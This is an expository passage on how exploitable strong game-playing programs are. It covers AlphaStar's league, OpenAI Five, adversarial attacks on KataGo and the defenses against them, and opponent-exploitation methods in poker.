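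In rock-paper-scissors, an exploiter would discover that Well works as soon as it tried it. In StarCraft II, a strategy like Well might require thousands of coordinated actions, so an exploiter's first attempts would probably lose. Imitating human games provides many strategies that exploration would miss, but the league could still miss strategies that humans rarely play or that agents execute badly at first.

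### Anonymous games and public challenges

AlphaStar's main test against humans was on Battle.net, StarCraft II's online matchmaking service. The final agents played 30 games with each race and reached Grandmaster, the highest league, with all three. The agents used anonymous accounts, and Vinyals and colleagues stopped an earlier round of testing after players identified them. The researchers explain that these conditions measured AlphaStar's strength but not, directly, how well opponents could exploit it in repeated play. An opponent who unknowingly played AlphaStar once could not study its habits.

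OpenAI tested OpenAI Five, its program for the five-against-five game Dota 2, under repeated play. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the program trained without a league, playing 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against older ones. In April 2019 it beat the world champions, Team OG, by two games to none, under rules that allowed 17 of the game's 117 heroes. OpenAI (2019) then opened the program to the public for four days to find out how exploitable it was. According to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*, the program did not learn during the event, so every team faced the same policy.

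OpenAI Five won 7,215 of its 7,257 competitive games, or 99.4%, against 3,193 teams. Human teams abandoned 3,140 of the games it won, and without those games its win rate is 99.0%. It lost 42 games to 29 teams, and Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports that one team beat it ten times. Three other teams won three games in a row.

The ten wins were consecutive, and the team used split-pushing throughout, attacking in several parts of the map instead of fighting as a group, according to ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2*. A team with an even chance in each game would win ten in a row about once in a thousand attempts, so this team very probably had a better than even chance. GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* quotes OpenAI's Greg Brockman as saying that nobody found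 the easy exploits typical of hand-programmed bots. These observations are compatible because a weakness that only one team could use still counts toward exploitability.

Another OpenAI experiment gives a much higher lower bound on exploitability. To test their final setup, Berner and colleagues trained a second program, Rerun, from scratch by self-play. After two months, Rerun won over 98% of its games against OpenAI Five, although it had not been trained to look for OpenAI Five's weaknesses. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, and the programs played both sides equally, OpenAI Five's exploitability was at least 0.96 out of a possible 1. OpenAI Five was therefore close to maximally exploitable, even though it had beaten the world champions and 99.4% of public challengers.

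### Better exploiters

AlphaStar had weaknesses that its league did not remove. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, point to published Battle.net games in which Grandmaster players easily beat it with the cannon rush, an uncommon strategy of building cannons near the opponent's base early on. They observe that AlphaStar rarely scouted effectively and so responded too slowly. DeepMind's validation agents had included a cannon rush, but improvement against those agents did not ensure that AlphaStar could handle the same strategy from a skilled human.

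Huang and colleagues suspected that AlphaStar's exploiters were searching too broadly. Their program, ROA-Star, made most exploiters follow a particular build order taken from human games. Half of the exploiters, called explorative, started from the imitation-trained network and practiced build orders that the main agent had trouble carrying out. Another 30%, called exploitative, started from the current main agent and refined build orders that already won it many games. The remaining 20% searched freely, as in AlphaStar. ROA-Star's agents also learned to predict the opponent's hidden units and buildings, and they received rewards for scouting that improved these predictions.

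Earlier work also tried to diversify the exploiters. *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes a league that generated training data at 1/73 of AlphaStar's rate and consumed it at 1/30. According to Huang and colleagues, its developers used different sets of human games to vary the exploiters' starting points.

To test their changes, Huang and colleagues built a copy of AlphaStar and trained it and their own system for 10 days with the same computing resources. They then had the two main agents each play 100 games against every player in both leagues.

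| | AlphaStar copy | ROA-Star |
|---|---|---|
| Main agent's lowest win rate | 1% | 44% |
| Main agent's average win rate | 70.2% | 84.1% |
| Relative population performance | 21.6% | 78.4% |

Both sides played Protoss, so the game value is zero and the lowest win rate gives a lower bound on exploitability. On the scale used above for OpenAI Five, the bound for the copy of AlphaStar is 0.98, close to the maximum, despite its average win rate of 70.2%. The bound for ROA-Star is 0.12, but this could be due to chance. A win rate over 100 games has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so the lowest of many such results would often fall to 44% even if all the pairings were equally matched.

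The experiment also suggests that exploiters in the copied league failed partly because they searched poorly. They gradually stopped winning against the main agent, whereas some exploiters in ROA-Star's league remained evenly matched with a stronger main agent. This is less direct evidence of why exploiters became less successful in DeepMind's own AlphaStar league, which trained for longer and with far more computing power.

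Huang and colleagues then had three professional players each play 20 games against a version of ROA-Star trained for 50 days. The players could study recordings between games and were encouraged to look for weaknesses. ROA-Star beat one player 12–8 and tied 10–10 with the other two. Huang and colleagues conclude that the professionals found no strategy that could beat it consistently, but they also report that ROA-Star led all three players early on and that its win rate fell as the players learned. In the two tied series, the professionals must have won most of the games after ROA-Star took the lead. The final scores don't show this decline, and a longer series might have shown how far it would go.

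Training repeatedly against new adversaries is also a natural way to repair known weaknesses, and researchers have tried it with Go programs.

### Strong play without a league

More recent programs have reached the top level in large games with hidden information without a league. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, trained one such program, Ataraxos, to play Stratego, a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than 10^33 possible ways and tries to capture the opponent's flag.

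Ataraxos learned by self-play, using penalties like those in magnetic mirror descent to limit cycling. Early in training, the policy was highly random and changed in large steps. The randomness and step size then shrank together. Sokota and colleagues found that reducing the randomness too fast gave quick early gains but left the policy unable to learn much more and often easy to exploit. The main training run took a week on 16 GPUs, and training the whole system cost a few thousand dollars.

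Sokota and colleagues report Ataraxos's results against human experts instead of its exploitability. Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, played it 20 times over three weeks, which gave him time to adapt, and he knew that it would not adapt to him. He earned a fixed $1,000, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. Ataraxos won 15 games, lost 1 and drew 4. It then won 38 of 40 games against visitors to the 2025 world championship.

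The match with Niemeijer is better evidence against simple, repeatable exploits than AlphaStar's anonymous games, because he was looking for weaknesses in a fixed opponent. It still gives no positive lower bound on exploitability, since he lost on average, and 20 games is a tiny search compared with the 163 million that Ataraxos played in training. A trained adversary might target the way Ataraxos guesses hidden pieces. Ataraxos's search samples possible arrangements from a network trained on its own games, and it assumes that the opponent will play as Ataraxos would from then on. An opponent with unusual habits could make these guesses wrong, as a best responder did to the evolved search programs in Leduc hold'em.

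Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) report similar evidence in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a program to play this online strategy game through seven days of self-play on four GPUs. During two months on the public ladder, it ranked first in all ten weekly standings. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. The player in the longer series had far more chances than Niemeijer to find a repeatable win, but won only 26% of the 256 games.

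## Attacks on superhuman Go programs

David Wu released KataGo, an open-source Go program, in 2019. Professionals and amateurs practiced against it and used it to analyze their games for three years before researchers began training adversaries against it, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited its worst weaknesses before 2022. Their best adversary loses to amateurs, yet it wins almost every game against a version of KataGo that is much stronger than any human.

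In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the points of a grid. Adjacent stones of the same color form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by occupying its last liberty. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is safe, because an opponent's stone in either eye would have no liberties. The game ends when both players pass, and the player who controls more of the board wins.

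### Training against a frozen KataGo

Like AlphaZero, KataGo chooses its moves with a neural network and a tree search. It gets stronger with more visits, which are the positions the search examines before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that, without search, KataGo's best network of 2022 was about as strong as a top-100 European player, and that with 4,096 visits it was much stronger than the best humans.

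The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has at least this much access. They had the adversary play against a frozen copy of KataGo and trained it only on the adversary's moves, because the aim was to beat KataGo, not to imitate it.

The attack also required a change to the adversary's tree search. An AlphaZero-style search normally models the opponent as choosing moves in the same way as the searching program. It therefore misses the most useful traps, because a trap gains nothing if the modeled opponent avoids it. On the victim's turns, the new search instead draws a move from the victim's own network, which models KataGo as if it played without searching. A more accurate version runs the victim's whole search at each of these turns, but that multiplies the computation by the victim's number of visits.

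The adversary's network started from random weights, so at first it would have lost almost every game against a strong opponent. It could still learn something from lost games, because KataGo's training method, which the adversary shares, also teaches the network to predict details such as who will own each point at the end. The researchers also used a curriculum, in which the adversary first played early published versions of KataGo and moved to a later one whenever its win rate passed a threshold. After the latest network, it played the same network with increasing amounts of search. Timbers and colleagues had varied only the amount of search in their curriculum against AlphaZero.

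### The pass attack

The first successful adversary won 99.9% of its games against the latest KataGo network, which played without search. Training the adversary took the equivalent of 20.4 days on one Nvidia V100 GPU, or 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo.

The attack uses much the same trick that Timbers and colleagues' first adversary used against AlphaZero. The adversary secures one corner and leaves stray stones in areas that KataGo otherwise controls, and KataGo passes too early. Human players would have removed those stones before scoring. But under the Tromp-Taylor rules, a simple rule set for computer Go, KataGo gets no points for an area that still contains them, so the adversary's corner is enough to win.

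For this reason, some Go players dismissed the attack as a quirk of one set of rules, according to *How to Beat Superhuman AIs* (2023). KataGo had trained under these rules and was set to use them, so its losses still count toward exploitability, as AlphaZero's did. But the attack is weak evidence of how well KataGo judges a fight between groups. It also works poorly once KataGo searches. With only 8 visits, KataGo lost 15% of games to the adversary's usual search, but 88% to the version that simulates KataGo's search in full.

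Wang and colleagues then patched KataGo so that it could pass only when all its remaining legal moves were inside territory it could not lose. The pass adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program. The patch weakened KataGo only slightly, as the patched version won 46% of its games against the original.

### The cyclic attack

The researchers repeated their training against the patched program. A team member recalls in the discussion of *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* that the team considered canceling the run and let it continue only because they had idle processors. A few days later, the adversary's win rate suddenly rose. Training the adversary took 2,223 GPU-days, about 14% of KataGo's training compute.

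This adversary builds a group so that KataGo's stones form a ring when they surround it. The adversary then surrounds the ring from the outside and fills its liberties. KataGo could usually save the ring with a few moves, but its network estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture, when it is too late to save the ring.

The attack doesn't depend on how the players count the score. In six sample games on the team's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the adversary beat KataGo running without search by 106.5 to 137.5 points.

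If the players alternate colors, and a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, an adversary that wins a share $p$ of its games gives this lower bound on KataGo's exploitability:

$$\varepsilon \ge p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$$

The maximum is 1. The adversary used 600 visits per move in all the matches below.

| Victim | Victim's visits | Games | Adversary's wins | Lower bound on exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
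| Patched KataGo | No search | 1,048 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Patched KataGo | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% | 0.91 |
| Original KataGo | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% | 0.95 |
| Original KataGo | 1 million | 50 | 82% | 0.64 |
| Original KataGo | 10 million | 50 | 72% | 0.44 |

The last two results come from only 50 games each. With so few games, a 72% win rate has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, so the bound at 10 million visits could be as low as 0.2. Each row also describes a different policy, because KataGo can choose different moves when it searches longer. At 10 million visits, it needs over an hour per move even on expensive home hardware, which is too slow for ordinary play.

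Against KataGo with 4,096 visits, the adversary did best with 128 to 600 search visits of its own. Searching beyond 600 visits did not help and may have made it worse.

### Why the win rate is not enough

A bound near 1 is less remarkable in Go than in poker, because every existing Go program would probably lose most games to a perfect opponent. The best human players must also be close to maximally exploitable, since KataGo would win almost every even game against them.

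Someone who used more computing to train a better version of KataGo would beat the original often, but that would show only that KataGo still had room to improve. Wang and colleagues therefore tracked how much computing their adversary needed as well as how often it won. They also wanted it to lose to opponents that KataGo beats.

The adversary met this second condition easily. Tony Wang, a member of the team and a novice at Go, beat it convincingly. *Human games*, the team's page on this match, notes that the adversary's search predicted Wang's moves as if he were KataGo, so it may have played worse than it could have. Still, the adversary is weak if it needs an accurate copy of its opponent to avoid losing to a novice.

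These results form a cycle in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat novices, and a novice beats the adversary. Czarnecki and colleagues argued in 2020 that games like Go become more transitive as skill increases, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, A can be expected to beat C. If so, cycles should be rare when one of the players is as strong as KataGo, and Wang and colleagues present their adversary as a counterexample.

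Both findings can be true of different sets of players. People who learn from one another, and programs that learn by self-play, may well fall into a fairly consistent order, which would explain why ratings usually predict results. The adversary came from a search for a policy that beats one specific opponent, and ordinary training would be unlikely to produce it. One such policy is enough to make exploitability large, even if cycles are rare in normal competition.

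### Other programs and human attackers

The cyclic adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, without having trained against either. Its wins against both came from the cyclic attack. Neither win rate gives a positive lower bound on exploitability, but both are much higher than a novice-level player should achieve. In the discussion of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a team member calculates that a player would need to be in the world's top 250 to win 3.5% of games against the top-ranked human.

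An experienced player in the discussion of *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* explains why the adversary didn't win more games against programs other than KataGo. These programs misjudge the same final positions as KataGo, but they choose differently among moves that look equally good earlier in the game, and the adversary has memorized KataGo's choices. Even when winning, the adversary often makes mistakes that KataGo doesn't punish. Another program may find the right reply by accident, without its network detecting the danger. Human attackers tend to prevent such escapes once they are ahead.

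People can also carry out the attack without computer help. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned it by studying the adversary's games and won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on the Go server KGS. That puts the bot's exploitability at about 0.8 or more. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, which would normally let a professional beat any opponent. Pelrine used the same method to beat KataGo and Leela Zero playing with 100,000 visits, and other people have used it against ELF OpenGo, Sai and the Chinese program FineArt.

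### Training on the attack

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, this training had made KataGo nearly immune to the original adversary. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the new network won 94.1% of 2,000 games against that adversary without using search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days, after which it won 47% of games against the same network with 4,096 visits and 17.5% with 100,000. The retrained adversary still used a cyclic attack, in a slightly different form.

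In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether stronger defenses would hold, using three standards of robustness. A program is human-robust if nobody can make it commit a losing blunder that a person would avoid. Its training-compute robustness is the amount of computing needed to train an adversary that beats it. This resembles the measure Timbers and colleagues had suggested, the amount of training an adversary needs. Its inference-compute robustness is how efficiently it can overcome its weaknesses by searching longer.

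The table gives the results of the new attacks on each defense.

| Defense | New attack | Victim's visits | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positional training, December 2023 network | Gift attack | 512 | 91% |
| Positional training, December 2023 network | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Positional training, December 2023 network | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
| Positional training, May 2024 network | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
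| Nine rounds of iterated training | Cyclic, from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of iterated training | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of iterated training | Cyclic, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

#### Positional adversarial training

KataGo's developers kept adding attack positions to its training, including some that online players had found, until a few tenths of a percent of self-play games started from them. The December 2023 network had received more than twice as much of this training as the one from May. Tseng and colleagues nevertheless trained two kinds of adversary that beat it.

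One adversary used a new method, the gift attack, and took only 6% as much computing to train as its victim, KataGo. The attack relies on superko, a rule that forbids any move that would recreate an earlier board position. *Beyond the Board* (2024) shows a game in which KataGo first gives up two stones, a sacrifice that wouldn't have helped it even without superko. KataGo then needs to capture a stone in return, but superko forbids the move, and the adversary uses the delay to rescue a group that had been almost certain to be captured. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network receives an input that marks the moves superko forbids, so the blunder doesn't come from missing information.

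The other adversary used a cyclic attack again. Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training in February 2024, but another cyclic adversary still beat the May 2024 network in 56% of games at 65,536 visits. This adversary made KataGo form larger, more elongated rings.

#### Iterated adversarial training

Next, in each of nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo until its win rate against the latest adversary stopped improving, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself to maintain its general strength.

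Each version of KataGo learned to beat the adversary it had trained against in more than 95% of games at 256 visits. But the ninth adversary, trained with 26% as much compute as the final KataGo, still won 42% of games against it at 65,536 visits. To imitate an attacker with access only to the finished program, the researchers also trained an adversary that had never played the eight intermediate versions. It won 81% of games at 512 visits, using less than 5% of the victim's compute.

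A reader of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* predicted in early 2023 that this kind of training would make KataGo repeatedly forget what it had learned. For example, it might learn to avoid rings in one corner, then fall for them in the next, and forget the first lesson while learning the second. The experiment showed little forgetting. With at least 16 visits, each version of KataGo typically beat all the adversaries from earlier rounds, but it lost to new variants of the attack, which a human would find no harder to handle than the old ones.

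#### A vision transformer

KataGo and the other vulnerable open-source programs used convolutional networks, and the closed-source ones probably did too. These networks mainly combine information from neighboring points on the board. To test whether this design caused the weakness, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program from scratch with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. After 563 GPU-days of training, it won two of three games against professionals. *Adversarial policies in Go* rates it just short of superhuman at 32,768 visits.

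The original cyclic adversary, which had never played a transformer before, won 2.5% of its games against this transformer program at 512 visits. A version trained further against the program won 78% at 65,536 visits. The program also misjudged rings on boards as small as 11 × 11.

### What the defenses improved

All three defended programs remained exploitable, but some had become harder to attack. Adversarial training easily stopped any fixed attack, and new attacks often failed when the victim searched longer. Even after 1,401 GPU-days of training, the separately trained adversary won only 4% of games against the program trained over the nine rounds when that program used 4,096 visits. The original adversary had quickly learned to beat undefended KataGo at the same number of visits. The gift attack also became less effective as KataGo searched more.

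The nine rounds gave KataGo much less protection when it used little search. After 500 GPU-days, the separately trained adversary was winning over 60% of games at 256 visits. The original adversary had needed more GPU-days to learn to exploit KataGo before any of this training. The defense improved inference-compute robustness, but it did not consistently increase the compute needed to train a successful adversary.

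Over the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as the defense. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest looking for ways to produce many different attacks with less computing, or for training methods that generalize from a few attacks. They also mention training against a varied population of opponents, as in AlphaStar's league, and so do Wang and colleagues, but neither group tested this in Go.

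### Why rings fool the networks

Wu proposed an explanation in the discussion of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. To evaluate whether a group is in danger, a network has to estimate the group's liberties. A convolutional network could do this by passing running totals from stone to stone. For example, if the total at one stone is three and its western neighbor adds one liberty, the total passed on is four. This works for a line or a branching group, but in a ring the total can travel all the way around and be added to itself. The network might then count eight or twelve liberties for a ring that has four, and evaluate it as far too safe to capture.

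Some evidence supports this. Wu found that the network judges a position correctly if someone edits it to break the ring, even when the group inside is still surrounded. Wang and colleagues compared the network's internal activity on two positions that differed by one stone, one with a ring and one without. The activity was fairly similar up to layer 25, but a few channels differed strongly at layer 26, and adversarial training changed the same channels. This shows where the network processes the two positions differently, but it doesn't show that the network is counting liberties.

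A commenter on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* suspects that the network counts eyes twice instead. A group with many liberties can still die if it has no eyes, but a group with two or more eyes is safe almost regardless of what surrounds it. Counting eyes twice would therefore better explain why the network is so certain that the ring will survive.

The vision transformer also lost, which is evidence that convolution alone is not to blame. A team member reports that in an earlier test, convolutional networks with larger filters, which take in more of the board at each step, did no better. That test was less conclusive because the networks learned from old KataGo games. The transformer program and KataGo clearly share self-play training, which Tseng and colleagues consider a likely cause. Wu estimates that large rings in real danger occur in less than 0.1% of games, so a program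 in self-play rarely loses because its counting method fails on them.

The rarity of rings explains how the weakness arose better than why it has lasted. KataGo's later networks trained on many rings and still lost to new ones. In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu attributes this to the enormous number of possible combinations. Rings differ in size, eyes and liberties, and can be part of fights among three or four groups. People can usually generalize from a few examples, while the network seems to need examples of each kind.

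### "Superhuman on average"

The attacks led to a dispute about whether any Go program should be called superhuman. A post on the forum LessWrong was first titled *Go has been un-solved*. Readers objected that Go had never been solved, since no perfect policy for it was known, and the author renamed the post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. The post argues that a program can't be superhuman if strong human players can beat it.

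One critic replied that a person using the attack has help from a machine, since an adversary program found it with 7% to 14% of KataGo's training compute. The critic also doubted that beating the chess champion Magnus Carlsen would count as one's own achievement if it took millions of practice games against a perfect simulation of him. The comparison between human and machine weaknesses is uneven, because no one can train against a frozen copy of a human professional to see what weaknesses that would reveal. This doesn't excuse KataGo's particular blunder, though, because Tseng and colleagues found that even novices can easily learn to defend against the cyclic attack.

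Wu calls strong Go programs "superhuman on average" but not "in the worst cases" in Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* Adam Gleave, who worked on both studies, prefers "typically superhuman." These descriptions fit the evidence better than the post's title, because KataGo beats the best players in the world when they play normal Go but can lose to much weaker players who know the attack.

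### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

KataGo has changed considerably since Tseng and colleagues tested its May 2024 network. Its training website announced a very strong large network in April 2026, and AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* reports the release of a transformer network that makes fewer mistakes in complicated fights. The earlier transformer program showed that reading ordinary fights better doesn't necessarily mean rings are no longer a problem.

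Wu says in the Go Magic interview that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong. He still considers the research problem unsolved, because some rare combination of features can always defeat the network and nobody knows how to rule that out.

Human players have also had some success against recent programs. *シン・ジンソがKataGoに勝った夜、人間の囲碁はまだ終わっていないのか* (technews, 2026), a Japanese summary of a KED Global report, describes a July 2026 match between KataGo and Shin Jin-seo, South Korea's top player. Shin started each game with a two-stone advantage, lost the first game and won the next two. According to the summary, he won the deciding game through solid defense and territory, not with a ring. Because of the head start, the result gives no lower bound on KataGo's exploitability in even games.

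A month later Ke Jie, who lost to AlphaGo in 2017, said in a livestream that people can now beat the best programs by pretending to be hopeless at Go. According to the Chinese news report *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (凤凰网, 2026), Ke described messy play that the program follows until it collapses, and said the method works even when the program starts with nine extra stones. This resembles Pelrine's use of the cyclic attack. The report identifies the program as AlphaGo and gives no win rates, so it doesn't show whether the method still works against KataGo's recent networks.

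KataGo's published ratings can't establish how robust its newest network is, because they come entirely from games between KataGo networks. The project uses a variety of networks to avoid rock-paper-scissors effects, but opponents that all learned from similar self-play games would rarely attempt a cyclic attack. Measuring the newest network's robustness would require training a new adversary against it, which could again take thousands of GPU-days.

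## Beating a particular opponent against staying hard to exploit

Suppose an opponent in rock-paper-scissors always plays Rock. No policy can both earn the most against this opponent and have the lowest exploitability. A policy that plays each move a third of the time has an exploitability of 0 but earns 0 per round on average. Always playing Paper earns 1 per round, the most possible, but has an exploitability of 1, because an opponent who switched to Scissors would win every time.

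Exploitability measures how a policy does against only the worst-case opponent. In *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games*, Ganzfried (2025) treats a player's goal as earning as much as possible from its actual opponents, and objects that equilibrium play makes no use of what the player could learn about them. The program that wins the most from its actual opponents may not be the hardest to exploit. PULPO won the 2010 poker competition's event for total winnings, although it was the second most exploitable of the seven programs that researchers measured.

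### The restricted Nash response

A player rarely knows an opponent's policy exactly, but may have a model of it from earlier games. To hedge against errors in the model, the player can flip a biased coin before each game, playing the best response to the model on heads and an equilibrium policy on tails. *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies* (Johanson and Bowling, 2009) uses this method as a baseline. Suppose the coin has a one-third chance of heads and the opponent always plays Rock. A player who chooses Paper on heads and the uniform policy on tails earns 1/3 per round and has an exploitability of 1/3. A higher chance of heads raises both figures equally.

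Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, found a better compromise. They change the game so that the opponent has to follow the model with probability $p$ and can play freely otherwise. They then solve the changed game, and the player's half of the solution is called a restricted Nash response. Because the free part of the opponent's play does as much damage as possible, the player's policy $\pi$ maximizes

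$$p\,u(\pi, m) + (1-p)\,\big(v - \varepsilon(\pi)\big)$$

where $u(\pi, m)$ is what the policy earns against the model $m$, $v$ is the game value and $\varepsilon(\pi)$ is the policy's exploitability. If the model always plays Rock, the solution changes twice as $p$ rises from 0 to 1.

| Probability $p$ that the opponent must play Rock | Restricted Nash response | Winnings against always-Rock | Exploitability |
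|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Each move a third of the time | 0 | 0 |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | Paper 2/3, Rock 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Above 2/3 | Always Paper | 1 | 1 |

When $p$ is below 1/3, the opponent can use its free rounds to offset the forced Rocks and play every move equally often overall, so the player has nothing to exploit. In the middle range, the player stops playing Scissors, the only move that loses to Rock. It then earns 2/3 per round from the Rock player, twice what the coin flip earns at the same exploitability.

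Johanson and colleagues prove that, for any $p$ above zero, no equally or less exploitable policy earns more against the model. When $p$ is below 1, this follows from the formula, because such a policy would make the sum larger.

### Winnings and exploitability in hold'em

They tested the method in limit hold'em against seven programs. To model a program, they typically recorded 5 million of its hands and counted how often it took each action in groups of similar situations. For two of the programs, PsOpti4 and A80, they varied $p$ and plotted the response's winnings against its exploitability. Both curves rise steeply and then flatten, so a player near the best-response end can become much less exploitable by giving up a small part of its winnings. These measurements come from an abstraction with 6.45 billion states, and exploitability in the full game may be much higher.

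For matches in the full game, the researchers chose $p$ so that each response had an exploitability of about 100 mbb/g within the abstraction. The table gives the winnings in mbb/g of a near-equilibrium policy and of the two responses designed for each opponent.

| Opponent | Near-equilibrium policy | Restricted Nash response | Best response to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 36 | 85 | 137 |
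| PsOpti6 | 123 | 234 | 330 |
| A60 | 93 | 582 | 2,170 |
| A80 | 41 | 293 | 1,048 |
| S1239 | 70 | 111 | 106 |
| S1399 | 68 | 112 | 118 |
| S2298 | 17 | 31 | 33 |

The best responses did badly against opponents they weren't designed for. A60, a very weak program, beat the best responses to all six of the other programs but lost to all seven restricted responses. Against a mixed field of all seven programs and the near-equilibrium policy, the restricted responses averaged 43 to 78 mbb/g, which is not clearly better than the near-equilibrium policy's 56. Restricted responses are useful mainly when the player has some idea which opponent it is facing.

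The method also needs a good model of the opponent. Johanson and Bowling built models of a program similar to Orange, the aggressive policy trained with altered payoffs. Even with a million recorded games, when $p$ was raised far enough, the response won more from the model but less from the program itself. With fewer than 100,000 games, raising $p$ made the response both more exploitable and less profitable.

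Their remedy, the data biased response, uses a separate probability for each information set. In one version, this probability is zero where nobody has seen the opponent act and rises to its maximum after ten observations, so the player assumes a worst-case opponent wherever it lacks evidence. With this change, the responses no longer overfitted the model. They remained safe to use with as few as 100 recorded games, although they gained very little with so few.

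### Risking only what the opponent has given away

A restricted Nash response accepts some loss to a worst-case opponent. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) defines safe exploitation as trying to profit from an opponent's mistakes while still guaranteeing at least the game value on average.

Ganzfried and Sandholm (2011) explain in *Game Theory-Based Opponent Modeling in Large Imperfect-Information Games* why it isn't safe to risk past winnings. Suppose a player has won $50 in the first 50 rounds of a fair game and now risks $1 a round for the next 50. The opponent may have played perfectly and been unlucky. In that case, the early rounds were worth nothing on average and the later ones can lose money, so the whole plan has a negative expected payoff.

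*Safe Opponent Exploitation* (2015) shows that a player can exploit an opponent safely, correcting a 2011 conclusion by the same researchers that this was impossible. The player can safely risk as much as the opponent's mistakes have been worth on average, leaving out luck. The paper calls these mistakes gifts, meaning choices that earn less than the opponent's game value against an equilibrium policy.

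Ordinary rock-paper-scissors has no gifts, because every move earns 0 against the uniform policy. A player therefore can't safely exploit an opponent who has played Rock a thousand times in a row, since the opponent might play Scissors next.

Adding the fourth move, Well, which loses only to Paper, makes Rock a gift, because the equilibrium mixture of Paper, Scissors and Well gains 1/3 on average whenever the opponent plays Rock. After one such round, the player can risk 1/3, even if it happened to lose that round. It can now play Paper two thirds of the time and Well one third. If the opponent plays Rock again, the player is certain to win. If the first Rock was bait, the player loses on average no more than the 1/3 it gained on average from the first round.

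Jeary and Turrini note that safe exploitation has worked in small games, where the equilibrium is usually known in advance, but that current methods don't scale to no-limit hold'em. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) allows a policy to adapt as long as it becomes no more exploitable than it was at the start, a standard that is easier to apply to imperfect programs.

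### Networks that learn to exploit

Two programs from 2026 learn to recognize weak opponents during a match. Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026), in *AlphaExploitem*, trained a network that reads the record of earlier hands against the same opponent before it acts. Its training opponents included past versions of itself and simple hand-written players, such as one that nearly always raises. The table gives average winnings per hand in Kuhn poker and Leduc, against the hand-written players from training and against new ones. The last column averages the most that anyone could win from each opponent. (The paper labels its units inconsistently, but the figures appear to be in chips.)

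| Opponents | Equilibrium policy | AlphaExploitem without the record | AlphaExploitem | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn, from training | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Kuhn, new | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Leduc, from training | 0.41 | 0.54 | 1.10 | 1.53 |
| Leduc, new | 0.53 | 0.52 | 1.16 | 1.92 |

Much of AlphaExploitem's success came from adapting to its opponents, since hiding the record cut its winnings by half or more. In Leduc it won slightly more from new opponents than from familiar ones, but only because the new ones were weaker. It took a smaller share of the available winnings from the new opponents, 60% compared with 72%.

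Caen, Winands and Soemers (2026), in *StratFormer*, trained a network first to predict opponents' actions and then to move from equilibrium play toward best responses. They tested it in Leduc against 12 new opponents, covering six styles of play at two strengths each. On average, it won 0.106 big blinds per hand more than an equilibrium policy did on the same deals. Most of this came from one wildly aggressive opponent, against whom it gained 0.821. Its average gain against the other 11 was only 0.041, and against a player who called slightly too often, it did 0.171 worse than the equilibrium policy. The 12 opponents were exploitable for 0.46 big blinds per hand on average, so StratFormer's average gain was less than a quarter of what was available.

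Caen and colleagues made these opponents by changing how often an equilibrium policy played each of the actions it already mixed. Each of those actions is a best response to equilibrium play, so the opponents give essentially no gifts. The equilibrium policy therefore broke even against them, apart from luck. A player limited to safe exploitation could have won almost nothing from them, so StratFormer had to take risks to make its gains.

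Neither study measured how large those risks were, because both tested their programs against a fixed equilibrium policy instead of computing exploitability. AlphaExploitem came close to breaking even in Leduc, and StratFormer did 0.05 big blinds per hand worse than the equilibrium policy did against itself. The test can't establish what Caen and colleagues describe as near-equilibrium safety, because an equilibrium policy doesn't adjust its play to exploit weaknesses. It also doesn't cover opponents who play badly to teach an adaptive program a bad habit and then exploit that habit.

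### Testing the model before acting on it

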